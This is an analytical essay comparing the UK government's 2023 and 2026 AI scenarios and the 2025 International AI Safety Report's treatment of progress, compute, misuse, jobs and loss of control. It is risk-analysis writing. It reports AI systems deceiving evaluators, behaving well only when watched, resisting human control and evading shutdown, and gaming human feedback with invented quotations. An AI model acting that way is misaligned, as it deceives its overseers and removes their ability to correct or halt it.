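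The Government Office for Science judged that Knife Edge, despite its safety score of 4, has "the most potential to end with a catastrophic outcome". The score mostly reflects how well safety measures have worked up to 2030, but the catastrophe could happen afterwards. Evaluators cannot tell whether the system is safe or only behaves well because it recognises that they are testing it. The system might also be able to improve its own code, and by then society has come to depend on it. Some of the experts thought this kind of catastrophe implausible by 2030, but others found the scenario plausible enough to be worth planning for.

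### The 2026 revision

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote all the scenarios. It broadly kept the five uncertainties but renamed safety to security and use to adoption. It also made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from how many jobs they lose to it.

The office now groups the scenarios by how AI capabilities progress. If progress has slowed by 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress has continued, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. If it has taken off, AI outperforms human experts at almost all of them.

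| Scenario (2026) | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

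The access score for Slow Burn comes from the narrative. An annex comparing the old and new sets puts it at 2.

In Slow Burn, people use AI widely but give it little autonomy, and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms, people still supervise most AI work, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but firms replace large numbers of office workers and most of the profits go overseas. In Take-Off, AI systems speed up AI research itself, and the leading system has secretly acquired goals that make it resist human control.

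The causes of the slowdowns resemble the list in Annex A. Progress in Slow Burn slows after 2028 because of limited compute, the limits of current architectures and a shortage of data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips. The scenarios with higher adoption and labour displacement require the total computing power of the world's AI chips to keep growing exponentially, training to keep becoming more efficient, and AI to become much cheaper than a human worker for the same job. The office called all of this highly uncertain and recommended more modelling of the technical limits.

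At the top of the range, Take-Off replaces Knife Edge and absorbs themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI. The office also lowered Knife Edge's safety score from 4 to 1, saying that this reflected the scenario's themes more accurately. The scenario with the greatest potential for catastrophe therefore no longer has a good safety score. But the only scenario with a capability of 5 now also has the worst security, so readers could wrongly infer that the most capable AI must be the least secure.

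In 2023 the office also treated superintelligence, an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every cognitive task, as a "wildcard" that was possible but not likely by 2030. The main set now includes a scenario close to this. In Take-Off, AI also improves AI, but the resulting systems stop slightly short of superintelligence, outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office did not estimate the likelihood of its scenarios, so including Take-Off does not mean that it now considers this outcome likely.

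### How far the bottom of the range rose

In the AI Disappoints scenario, the AI systems of 2030 still make factual mistakes, struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and usually need close human supervision. Partly autonomous agents exist, but only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles use them. Disappointed investors move their money to fields such as fusion energy and quantum computing.

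The Government Office for Science replaced this scenario with Slow Burn because it now thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. In Slow Burn, by 2030 AI outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and writes nearly all code. It handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant, and teams of agents plan, delegate and check one another's work. Skilled people are still better at open-ended tasks, such as setting strategy, negotiating and making sensitive judgements. A market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups, but the large technology companies survive and the market mostly recovers.

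Both scenarios have a capability score of 1, but the scores come from different scales. The low end of the 2023 scale was a system that only responds to requests. AI had passed that point by 2026, when agents could carry out long tasks with little human help. The office defined the 2026 scale relative to the AI of that year, and even its minimum means systems substantially more capable than those available then.

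AI Wild West (2023) and its successor, Open Frontier (2026), show the same shift. The office lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 to make clear that the new scenario represents a slowdown, but Open Frontier describes more powerful AI. Its most harmful tools can conduct hacking campaigns that last for weeks, while those in Wild West clone voices and produce deceptive text and video.

The capability forecast in the AI Disappoints scenario proved wrong within three years. Its forecast of slow adoption has held up better, since only about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees at those firms used it. Parts of the Slow Burn scenario may also arrive early, since the office reported that AI already surpassed experts in certain domains in 2026.

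### Serious harm on the slow trajectory

In 2023 the Government Office for Science accepted that misuse could grow even if AI capability stayed low, but it discussed loss of human control mainly as a danger from much more capable systems. In the 2026 edition, it concluded that AI could cause significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements". Its examples were cyberattacks, scientific abilities that also help people make weapons, human dependence on AI, and AI systems operating outside human control.

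The 2023 argument was roughly that people might lose control of AI if it became much more capable. By 2026 the office thought that significant harm, including harm from uncontrolled systems, was also possible on the slow trajectory. Someone who expects progress to stall can therefore no longer treat the risk on that path as negligible, and an overall estimate would have to include it, although the office did not quantify it.

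Slow Burn and Open Frontier both set capability at 1, so the difference in harm between them comes from other factors. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws, and they generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, some of the leading models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and easily remove their safeguards. Operators occasionally lose control of a system through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one agent to another. Some of these rogue systems coordinate large numbers of copies, gather resources, evade shutdown and become more capable over time.

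The office is concerned mainly because safety research lags behind capabilities. No known method reliably makes models act as their operators intend, and investment in capabilities may be more than 100 times investment in solving this problem. The office therefore expected AI to reach human level in dangerous fields such as hacking before anyone had a robust solution. A slowdown would give researchers more time, but in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier investors also cut funding for safety research.

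The finding concerns significant harm, which is a much lower threshold than an existential threat. The office mentions an existential threat in only one of the five narratives, Take-Off, and there only as the most extreme case in the outlook towards 2040. The phrase "without dramatic capability improvements" refers to improvements on the AI of 2026, which could already work autonomously for hours and surpass experts in some fields. Much of the progress that the earlier warnings depended on had happened by then, so the office was not concluding that the chatbots of 2023 were more dangerous than it had thought.

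### No new policy and no benign futures

All ten scenarios also follow a "policy off" rule, which assumes that the UK government introduces no new policy on AI. One of the main findings of 2026 is that AI could cause serious, perhaps even existential, harm "without government intervention". The quoted phrase only restates that assumption. The office wrote no scenarios with intervention, so the exercise can't show whether intervention would prevent the harm.

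The assumption probably exaggerates some dangers much more than others. UK ministers could do a lot about the unemployment in Transformation Economy, for instance through taxes and retraining. They would have far less influence on Take-Off, where a partnership between the US government and American companies controls the misaligned system. The Government Office for Science warned in 2023 against overstating what any single government can do. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the most serious scenario just because the UK is bound to act.

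The revised set does not follow the rule strictly. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, so this scenario seems to contain some UK policy. It is also the most favourable of the five, and its high security score depends partly on those standards.

In 2023 the office deliberately left out any largely benign future. Most of its experts thought that comprehensively addressing the risks would require new policy, so a benign future without new policy would have been hard to defend. However, no scenario reflected the view of the minority who may have expected AI to turn out well without new laws. The office described possible benefits, such as better public services and faster scientific research, in a separate passage.

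The office chose the five scenarios partly because they were difficult, but readers who find serious trouble in all of them could easily conclude that trouble is almost certain. It also commissioned a research company to discuss the scenarios with members of the public. The participants found the risks easy to imagine and the main opportunities harder to grasp. This was a small, quick exercise, and the lack of any favourable scenario may partly explain the result.

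For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science made balance one of its principles and added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a fairer picture of risks and opportunities. But the worst case also became worse. In Knife Edge, evaluators only suspect that the AI may be deceiving them, whereas in Take-Off it already is. The scenarios now cover a wider range of outcomes, still with no indication of which are more likely.

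Other people's summaries of the scenarios leave out some of the conditions. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article for civil servants, includes the warning about existential harm with the words "without government intervention", and says that the scenarios are not predictions. But it does not mention that the office excluded UK policy from every scenario, or that serious harm might not require dramatic progress. Its readers could reasonably take the warning as a finding about what happens when governments fail to act.

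When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it took high AI capability as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This makes sense for testing plans against demanding conditions, but it treats continued progress as certain rather than conditional. It also leaves out Open Frontier, the scenario in which slower progress still leads to serious harm.

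## The 2025 International AI Safety Report on the pace of progress

The Government Office for Science expressed its uncertainty about AI progress through five scenarios for 2030. In the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, Bengio expressed similar uncertainty as a range of speeds, saying that general-purpose AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. The report's judgements about future risks depend heavily on how fast AI advances.

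### The dispute behind the three paces

Bengio had set out the same three paces in the interim report of May 2024. At that time, some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Bengio did not say how many experts held each view. The chapters on future capabilities in the interim and 2025 reports do not give a rate for any of the three paces.

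The experts mostly agreed that models had scored higher on a wide range of tests as developers used more compute and data, but they disagreed about what those scores meant. One group saw real gains in understanding and reasoning. They thought AI could reach a broadly human level at most cognitive tasks with much more compute and perhaps some moderately new ideas.

The other group thought that scaling deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind all these systems, could not supply some missing parts of intelligence. These included common sense, an understanding of cause and effect, the ability to form abstractions from a few examples, and a flexible model of the world. On this view, human-level AI requires a conceptual breakthrough. Such breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict, and companies with tools built around existing methods may be slow to adopt a new one. Bengio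 therefore thought that human-level AI could take many years.

He added that the two views could be compatible. The models of 2024 reasoned worse than most people, but each generation reasoned better than the last, and researchers were already trying to adapt them for careful, step-by-step reasoning. Later that year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the full report, Bengio wrote that this approach might be a more effective kind of scaling, which could overcome earlier limitations or take over if ordinary scaling produced diminishing returns.

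### Evidence for and against further scaling

Bengio made a stronger claim in the full report than in the interim one, writing that the available evidence, as well as expert opinion, supported each of the three possible paces of progress.

The optimists could point to scaling laws that had held while training compute grew by factors of between a million and a billion. They could also point to MATH, a set of problems ranging from primary-school exercises to ones that challenge winners of international competitions. Models scored about 5% when the test came out in 2021, and o1 scored 94.8% three years later, about as well as a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models had also solved competition problems whose solutions were not in their training data, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone.

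The sceptics could point to strange failures, such as a model that was trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany but could not always answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" Some developers had trained models on test answers, which made the scores meaningless. Some scaling laws were also based on few observations. But nobody had shown that the main scaling laws were breaking down, despite repeated news reports that they were.

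Neither side has enough evidence for its conclusion. The Scholz example shows that a model's knowledge can be patchy, but a claim that AI has a permanent limit needs evidence about models that don't exist yet. Bengio also pointed out that a model may memorise in some cases and reason in others. On the optimists' side, a high score on short mathematics problems does not show that a model can carry out a long project with unclear goals.

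Bengio did not list the causes of each pace separately, but his chapter implies roughly the following.

| Pace | What would produce it |
|---|---|
| Slow | Scaling stops overcoming the models' limitations and no breakthrough replaces it, or developers run short of data, chips, money or power |
| Rapid | Compute, data and algorithms keep improving at recent rates, and models keep benefiting |
| Extremely rapid | Inference scaling adds to those gains, AI speeds up AI research, or someone finds a much better algorithm |

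### The projections for training compute

The chapter also gives figures for the resources used in training. The last column below shows what each annual rate would amount to after three years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 64x |
| Training data | 2.5x | 16x |
| Energy used in training | 3x | 27x |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3x (more uncertain) | 27x |
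| Efficiency of hardware | 1.3x | 2.2x |

If these trends continued, Bengio wrote, developers would train models with roughly 100 times the compute of the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. These figures are rounded, so they imply different growth rates, about 4.6-fold a year to reach 100 times in three years and about 3.7-fold a year to reach 10,000 times in seven. The starting date also matters, because fourfold annual growth from March 2023, when the baseline model GPT-4 came out, would reach 100 times in the middle of 2026.

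The interim report had given wider ranges for the end of 2026, projecting 40 to 100 times the compute, used 3 to 20 times more efficiently, for an effective increase of 120 to 2,000 times. The full report kept only the top of the compute range and raised the efficiency gain to about 27 times, for an effective increase of about 2,700 times. In eight months, the projected inputs had risen above the top of the earlier range, while the range for capabilities had not changed.

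The estimate that training efficiency grows threefold a year may be too high. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports results from small models trained with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better architectures and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year. But these models were far smaller than frontier models, and Bengio had noted that some improvements have larger effects at larger scales.

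Even a perfect projection of compute would not be a forecast of capabilities. A scaling law typically has this form:

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next word and C is training compute. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. If C quadruples every year, the removable error (L − E) shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the absolute improvement gets smaller each year. The formula predicts only this error, not abilities such as hacking. Bengio wrote that it was unclear how the extra compute would translate into capabilities, or whether the returns would justify the cost.

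### Bottlenecks in data, chips, capital and energy

The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that training compute could probably keep growing at its recent rate until about 2030, and that this growth was more likely to become infeasible after that. It relied mainly on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, who estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow. The figure for capital below comes from the interim report.

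| Constraint | Estimate for a single run by 2030 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Enough for 100,000 times GPT-4's compute | Factories take three to five years to build |
| Data | Enough for 1,000 to 10 million times | How much images and sound help a model with text |
| Communication between chips | Limit between 10,000 and 10 million times | New techniques might raise the limit |
| Energy | The largest run would need 1 to 5 gigawatts | Local supply |
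| Capital | Cash reserves cover 100 to 1,000 times the runs of early 2024 | Whether investors will pay for more |

A training run has to satisfy all the constraints at once, so the tightest one sets the limit. Continuing the trend would require 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Chip production could support comfortably more than that, but the low estimate for data allows only a tenth of it, and the low estimate for communication allows only just enough. Companies would also have to spend well beyond their existing reserves. Energy looked more manageable, since one provider had already bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, close to the low end of what the largest run would need. "Feasible" is a fair description of the central estimates, but the run would still depend on several of these constraints turning out favourably.

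The data constraint could also make progress uneven. Human-written text on the internet may run out by 2030. If it does, developers can partly replace it with text that models generate. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In medical research, checking one answer may take months or years of experiments. Models could therefore advance extremely rapidly in some fields and slowly in others, so no single pace would describe progress overall.

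### AI that speeds up AI research

The extremely rapid pace is much more plausible if AI can do a large share of AI research, a possibility the UK government had raised in 2023. The International AI Safety Report cited an experiment in which Wijk and colleagues gave AI agents and expert engineers the same open-ended research engineering problems. The agents did better when both groups had two hours or less, but the engineers did better with eight hours.

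Engineering takes more time than any other activity in AI development, so this result matters for the pace of progress. But a system that does well for two hours and then falls behind speeds up only part of an engineer's job. Bengio wrote that the overall effect on the pace of progress had received little study.

Researchers have since studied AI's effect on the speed of AI research more closely, but much of the evidence is secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping competitors to move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.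 Outsiders therefore still have to rely heavily on trust when judging the mechanism most likely to produce the fastest trajectory.

### The Chair's note on o3

The experts finished writing the report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front. He wrote that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that it outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of these tests.

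The most surprising result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out an abstract rule from a few examples. The sceptics had named abstraction from limited data as something deep learning lacked. Bengio, the report's Chair, called the result a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. The admission stands out because the disclaimer says the report does not represent the Chair's views. It is also good evidence for keeping the range wide, because a leading expert had underestimated a particular AI ability until shortly before publication.

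Bengio took the o3 results as evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or accelerate. He thought inference scaling might overcome some previous limitations, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that developers could reduce the cost of this technique. But he did not narrow the range of possible paces or say how much more likely the faster ones had become.

Bengio told readers to interpret the report's risk assessments in the knowledge that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them. He said the new trends could affect cyber and biological attacks, loss of control, jobs and energy use, and noted that o3 might also help defenders. There was no public information yet about how o3 performed on open-ended work, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. Bengio therefore could not say how much readers should adjust the assessments. That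 was reasonable a few weeks after the first test results, but it meant that the assessments were already out of date on the day of publication.

### Training runs and pretraining loss to late 2026

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders can check the 100-fold projection only roughly. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated in December 2026 that its recent frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including later training. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, so those models used at most about five times as much. Bengio warned that estimates for undisclosed models such as GPT-4 could be wrong by a factor of five. Even if GPT-4 used only a fifth of the estimate, those Anthropic models would have used at most 25 times its compute.

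The statement isn't conclusive because, as a reply in the same thread pointed out, it covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the largest ones may have used more compute. Other companies may also have used more. But the statement does include models that advanced the frontier using far less compute than projected. Anyone who judged 2026 AI capabilities by training compute would have underestimated those models.

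Total computing capacity has grown more slowly than the projection for single runs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They work at Epoch AI, a research group with two members who also helped write the 2025 report. If total capacity grows at the same rate, fourfold yearly growth in the largest run would require its share of the world's AI chips to rise by 60% every year, which could continue for a while but not indefinitely.

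OpenAI's data on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a sharp change in 2026. The company published the log-perplexity of its models, a measure of error also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. A lower number means better predictions.

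Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. This means that the probability a typical model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Steady growth in compute cannot explain the acceleration, because under a scaling law it produces ever smaller absolute improvements.

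The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, some of the steep fall in loss was catching up rather than a lasting acceleration, and need not continue. The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Averaged over the whole period, the fitted lines imply a fall of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the early rate. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of unseen text was small.

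Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes current models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, the model in Bengio's note. The two had nearly equal pretraining losses, yet GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's models therefore improved rapidly during years when its pretraining barely advanced.

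Direct measures of capability suggest that progress sped up around the time the report came out. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of its four metrics around the arrival of reasoning models such as o1. The fourth metric gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This is a small example of the uneven progress one would expect from Bengio's discussion of data.

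Later gains are harder to interpret. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the slope of Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's slope doubled in late 2025. Some observers attributed the second change to AI systems that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have made the same improvement in reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. A one-time doubling at each company is rapid progress. But if AI systems are speeding up AI research, further accelerations should follow, and that would be a much better reason to call the pace extremely rapid.

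Progress was not slow in 2025 or 2026, so the experts who had called a slowdown by far the most likely outcome were wrong about those two years. The evidence cannot show whether progress was rapid or extremely rapid, because the International AI Safety Report does not define the boundary between them.

### The effect of regulation

Bengio wrote in 2025 that the pace of progress was not a purely technical question and might depend on how governments regulate AI, but neither report discusses how different regulatory approaches would change it. The British scenarios explicitly assume that the UK introduces no new policy. Bengio made no such assumption, so it is unclear whether his slow-progress case includes a deliberate slowdown by governments.

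This omission has become more important because developers are now discussing limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for companies to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which they would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned that companies might respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, or use the waiting time to find better training methods. A rule that restricts one source of progress may therefore slow AI much less than it appears to. The chapter's figures on compute, data and algorithms would have been a good starting point for estimating how much such a rule would slow progress.

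### Whether the range could have been wrong

A forecast of anything from slow to extremely rapid progress can hardly fail. Only a halt or a decline would clearly have contradicted it, and few experts expected either. Because the forecast gives no rate for any of these paces, even a large surprise would have fitted somewhere in the range. Events did fall within the range, but this is very weak evidence that the experts understood AI progress well.

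Bengio had good reason to report a wide range, because his job was to summarise what the experts and the research supported, and they disagreed. A narrower range would have hidden some contributors' views and given governments false confidence. But the report lacks the information needed to judge that disagreement later. He could still have provided this by defining each pace by a measurable rate, asking every contributor for the probability of each, and publishing the spread of answers.

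Suppose one expert had given slow progress a 70% chance and another 10% (both numbers are invented). Once progress turned out not to be slow, the first expert would have assigned 30% to what happened and the second 90%. A reader who had trusted them equally should then trust the second three times as much on this question. No one can learn from the outcome in this way with only the published range.

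The objection applies much more to the headline range than to the rest of the chapter. The 100-fold projection for 2026 could turn out to be wrong, as could the estimates of when text will run out and how much power training will need. The range also had a practical use, since Bengio told policymakers to take all three paces into account. That is sound advice for a government that would otherwise have planned only for the pace it thought most likely. However, the range does not help a government with a limited budget decide which pace to prepare for most.

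The report also gives no end date for its range of possible rates of progress, so experts who expected a slowdown can still argue that it is coming. Bengio himself doubted that training compute could keep growing at the same rate after the 2020s.

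## The 2025 International AI Safety Report on risks that depend on future capabilities

Some risks depend much more than others on the pace of AI progress. Criminals were already using AI to imitate people's voices when the 2025 International AI Safety Report came out in January, and they could have carried on even if progress had stopped then. Losing control of AI would have required systems far more capable than any that existed at the time.

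The 2025 International AI Safety Report sorts risks by source: malicious use, malfunctions, and the wider effects of AI on society. Biased answers and loss of control both count as malfunctions, although biased answers are common and loss of control remains hypothetical. The table instead sorts the main risks by how much further AI progress they depend on.

| Risk | Further progress needed | Bengio's wording |
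|---|---|---|
| Scams, fake sexual images, bias, unreliable answers, privacy violations | None | "already well established" |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Some, and the risk grows with capability | evidence emerges as AI "becomes more capable" |
| Large-scale job losses | Probably a lot, along with wide adoption | "especially if it continues to advance rapidly" |
| Loss of control | Abilities well beyond those of early 2025 | "hypothetical future scenarios" |

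A harm counts as "established" if it has already happened, even if it is rare. The International AI Safety Report noted that harmful fake content was often reported but reliable statistics were lacking, and that researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations. Developers had methods to reduce all these harms, but no combination of methods fully solved the problem.

### Cyber and biological misuse

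In January 2025, the evidence on misuse covered only parts of an attack. Models could do hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. Researchers had built systems that found and exploited some software flaws on their own and, with human help, discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. In tests of planning biological weapons, a model sometimes did better than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from low to medium. The International AI Safety Report added that making such a weapon would still take substantial resources and expertise. Much of the relevant research was classified, so outsiders could not judge the risk properly.

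The report's first update, in October 2025, described stronger evidence of the same kind. It cited a study in which language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In a US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 61%. Criminals and state-linked groups were using models to analyse published software flaws and write code for hacking tools.

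The 2025 International AI Safety Report still called the biological evidence limited and contested. Many studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and experts disagreed about whether models would substantially help a realistic attacker. A virologist who gets good advice about a failed experiment already has a laboratory and years of training, which most would-be attackers lack.

AI companies responded to this uncertainty by adding protections before they had proof of danger. Anthropic could not establish that Claude 4 Opus had crossed its threshold for dangerous knowledge of weapons, but it could not rule this out either, so it released the model with stricter protections. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The companies could no longer argue, as they had for earlier models, that these models were too weak to be dangerous. Their decisions are evidence that models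 had moved closer to being dangerous, but they don't show that these models could have helped anyone build a weapon.

Bengio wrote in October 2025 that AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out a complete cyberattack without human guidance. No system completed one in AISI's tests until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026.

### Job losses

The risk of labour disruption is conditional on AI continuing to advance rapidly, so it depends on how soon AI gains new abilities as well as on what those abilities are. Bengio explained that if AI improves gradually over several decades, wages will probably adjust gradually too, but rapid gains in reliability and autonomy could cause sudden wage falls and job losses within a decade. Some economists thought widespread automation was possible within ten years, while others expected no sharp change. They disagreed largely because they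 expected AI to improve at different speeds.

The International AI Safety Report cited an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These figures include workers whom AI would make more productive, so they are not forecasts of job losses. More direct evidence came from an online freelance marketplace, where ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs posted by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after its release. Among US firms that used AI, 27% said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5% reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

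The effect on jobs also depends on whether businesses adopt the technology and whether demand for their products grows as costs fall. According to one study that Bengio cited, businesses would save money by automating only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could take over. By October 2025, models had improved a good deal and many office workers used them, yet Bengio found that overall figures for jobs and wages had changed little. There were some signs of falling employment among young workers in jobs that use AI heavily. Nine months is too short to refute a claim about the next decade, but it does show that changes in employment can lag well behind capabilities.

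### What counts as losing control

In its chapter on loss of control (starting on p. 100), the 2025 International AI Safety Report defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control means nobody has this ability or a clear way to regain it.

People could lose control passively, by delegating important decisions to AI and no longer checking them. An AI system could also actively undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. These correspond to the two routes in the UK's 2023 discussion paper.

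Bengio devoted most of the chapter to active loss of control, which researchers have studied much more. He wrote that its likelihood in a given period depends mainly on whether AI systems gain the necessary capabilities and whether any of them use those capabilities against human control. In symbols:

P(active loss of control) = P(capable) × P(use, given capable)

Here "capable" means that at least one system could undermine control in the setting where people have deployed it, and "use" means that such a system does so.

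The executive summary reports a "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. P(capable) was therefore close to zero for existing systems, and so was the product, whatever anyone believed about how a more capable system would behave. This is probably why experts who disagreed about much else could accept the statement.

In the chapter itself, the International AI Safety Report limits the consensus to active loss of control. This restriction makes sense because people can give up control to a fairly simple system if they trust it too much. The report cites research on automation bias, which has found many cases of people complacently following automated recommendations. Someone who reads only the summary could wrongly think the consensus also covers this danger.

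### The capabilities thought necessary

Researchers, many of them at AI companies, had proposed ten capabilities that might allow a system to undermine human control in some combination. Five of them would help it to get around people:

- deception, or systematically causing false beliefs
- scheming, or finding ways to pursue goals by evading oversight
- theory of mind, or working out what people believe and want
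- persuasion
- situational awareness, or using information about itself and its circumstances

Three other capabilities would help an AI system operate and survive: working autonomously on long tasks, hacking, and copying itself to new machines. The remaining two, general research ability and the ability to develop AI, could give it further capabilities. All ten definitions refer only to behaviour, so an evaluator can test for deception without deciding whether a system has beliefs or intentions.

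OpenAI tested its o1 model for all ten capabilities, or paid others to do so, before releasing it in 2024. The tests found basic versions of several. One outside organisation reported strong gains in theory of mind and a basic ability to carry out simple scheming. The International AI Safety Report also describes modest progress in programming, using computers autonomously and gaining unauthorised access to systems. Many of the ten capabilities had no widely accepted test, and researchers disagreed about how to interpret some of the results.

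Nobody knew which combination of abilities would be enough for a model to escape control. As in the 2023 discussion paper, the answer depends partly on people's countermeasures. It also depends on the setting, since a system with access to a power grid needs fewer abilities to cause a crisis than one confined to a chat window. A statement that a model is too weak to escape control may therefore hold only under certain countermeasures and in certain settings. It can become false without any change in the model, for instance if a company gives the model access to more systems.

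Bengio then wrote that if progress was extremely rapid, it was impossible to rule out that AI would gain the necessary capabilities within the next several years. At the two slower paces, he considered this unlikely. These judgements are the closest the chapter comes to conditional probabilities, but only "unlikely" puts even a rough upper limit on the chance. Because the boundary between rapid and extremely rapid progress is undefined, readers in late 2026 also cannot tell which judgement now applies.

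### Whether a capable system would use them

A system with these abilities might never use them against people, so concern about loss of control also requires a reason to expect that it would.

An AI system might do this because somebody instructs it to, a possibility the UK government had already raised in 2023. Bengio quoted a founder of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. But there was little evidence about how many people would act on such a view, and researchers had done little work on safeguards against those who would.

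The other main reason is misalignment, which Bengio traced largely to faulty training. In one experiment, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries and often missed errors. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, including some with invented quotations.

A system can also learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a simple AI system for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin always appeared in the same place during early training. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found little evidence that this problem was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI at the time.

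It was unclear whether either problem would get worse. As tasks become more complex, people find it harder to judge the results, and more capable systems are better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback. But training on human feedback had greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers, and training on more varied examples usually helps systems learn what was intended. However, a system that can tell when people are watching could learn to behave well only then, which Bengio compared to a dog that stays off the sofa when its owner is at home.

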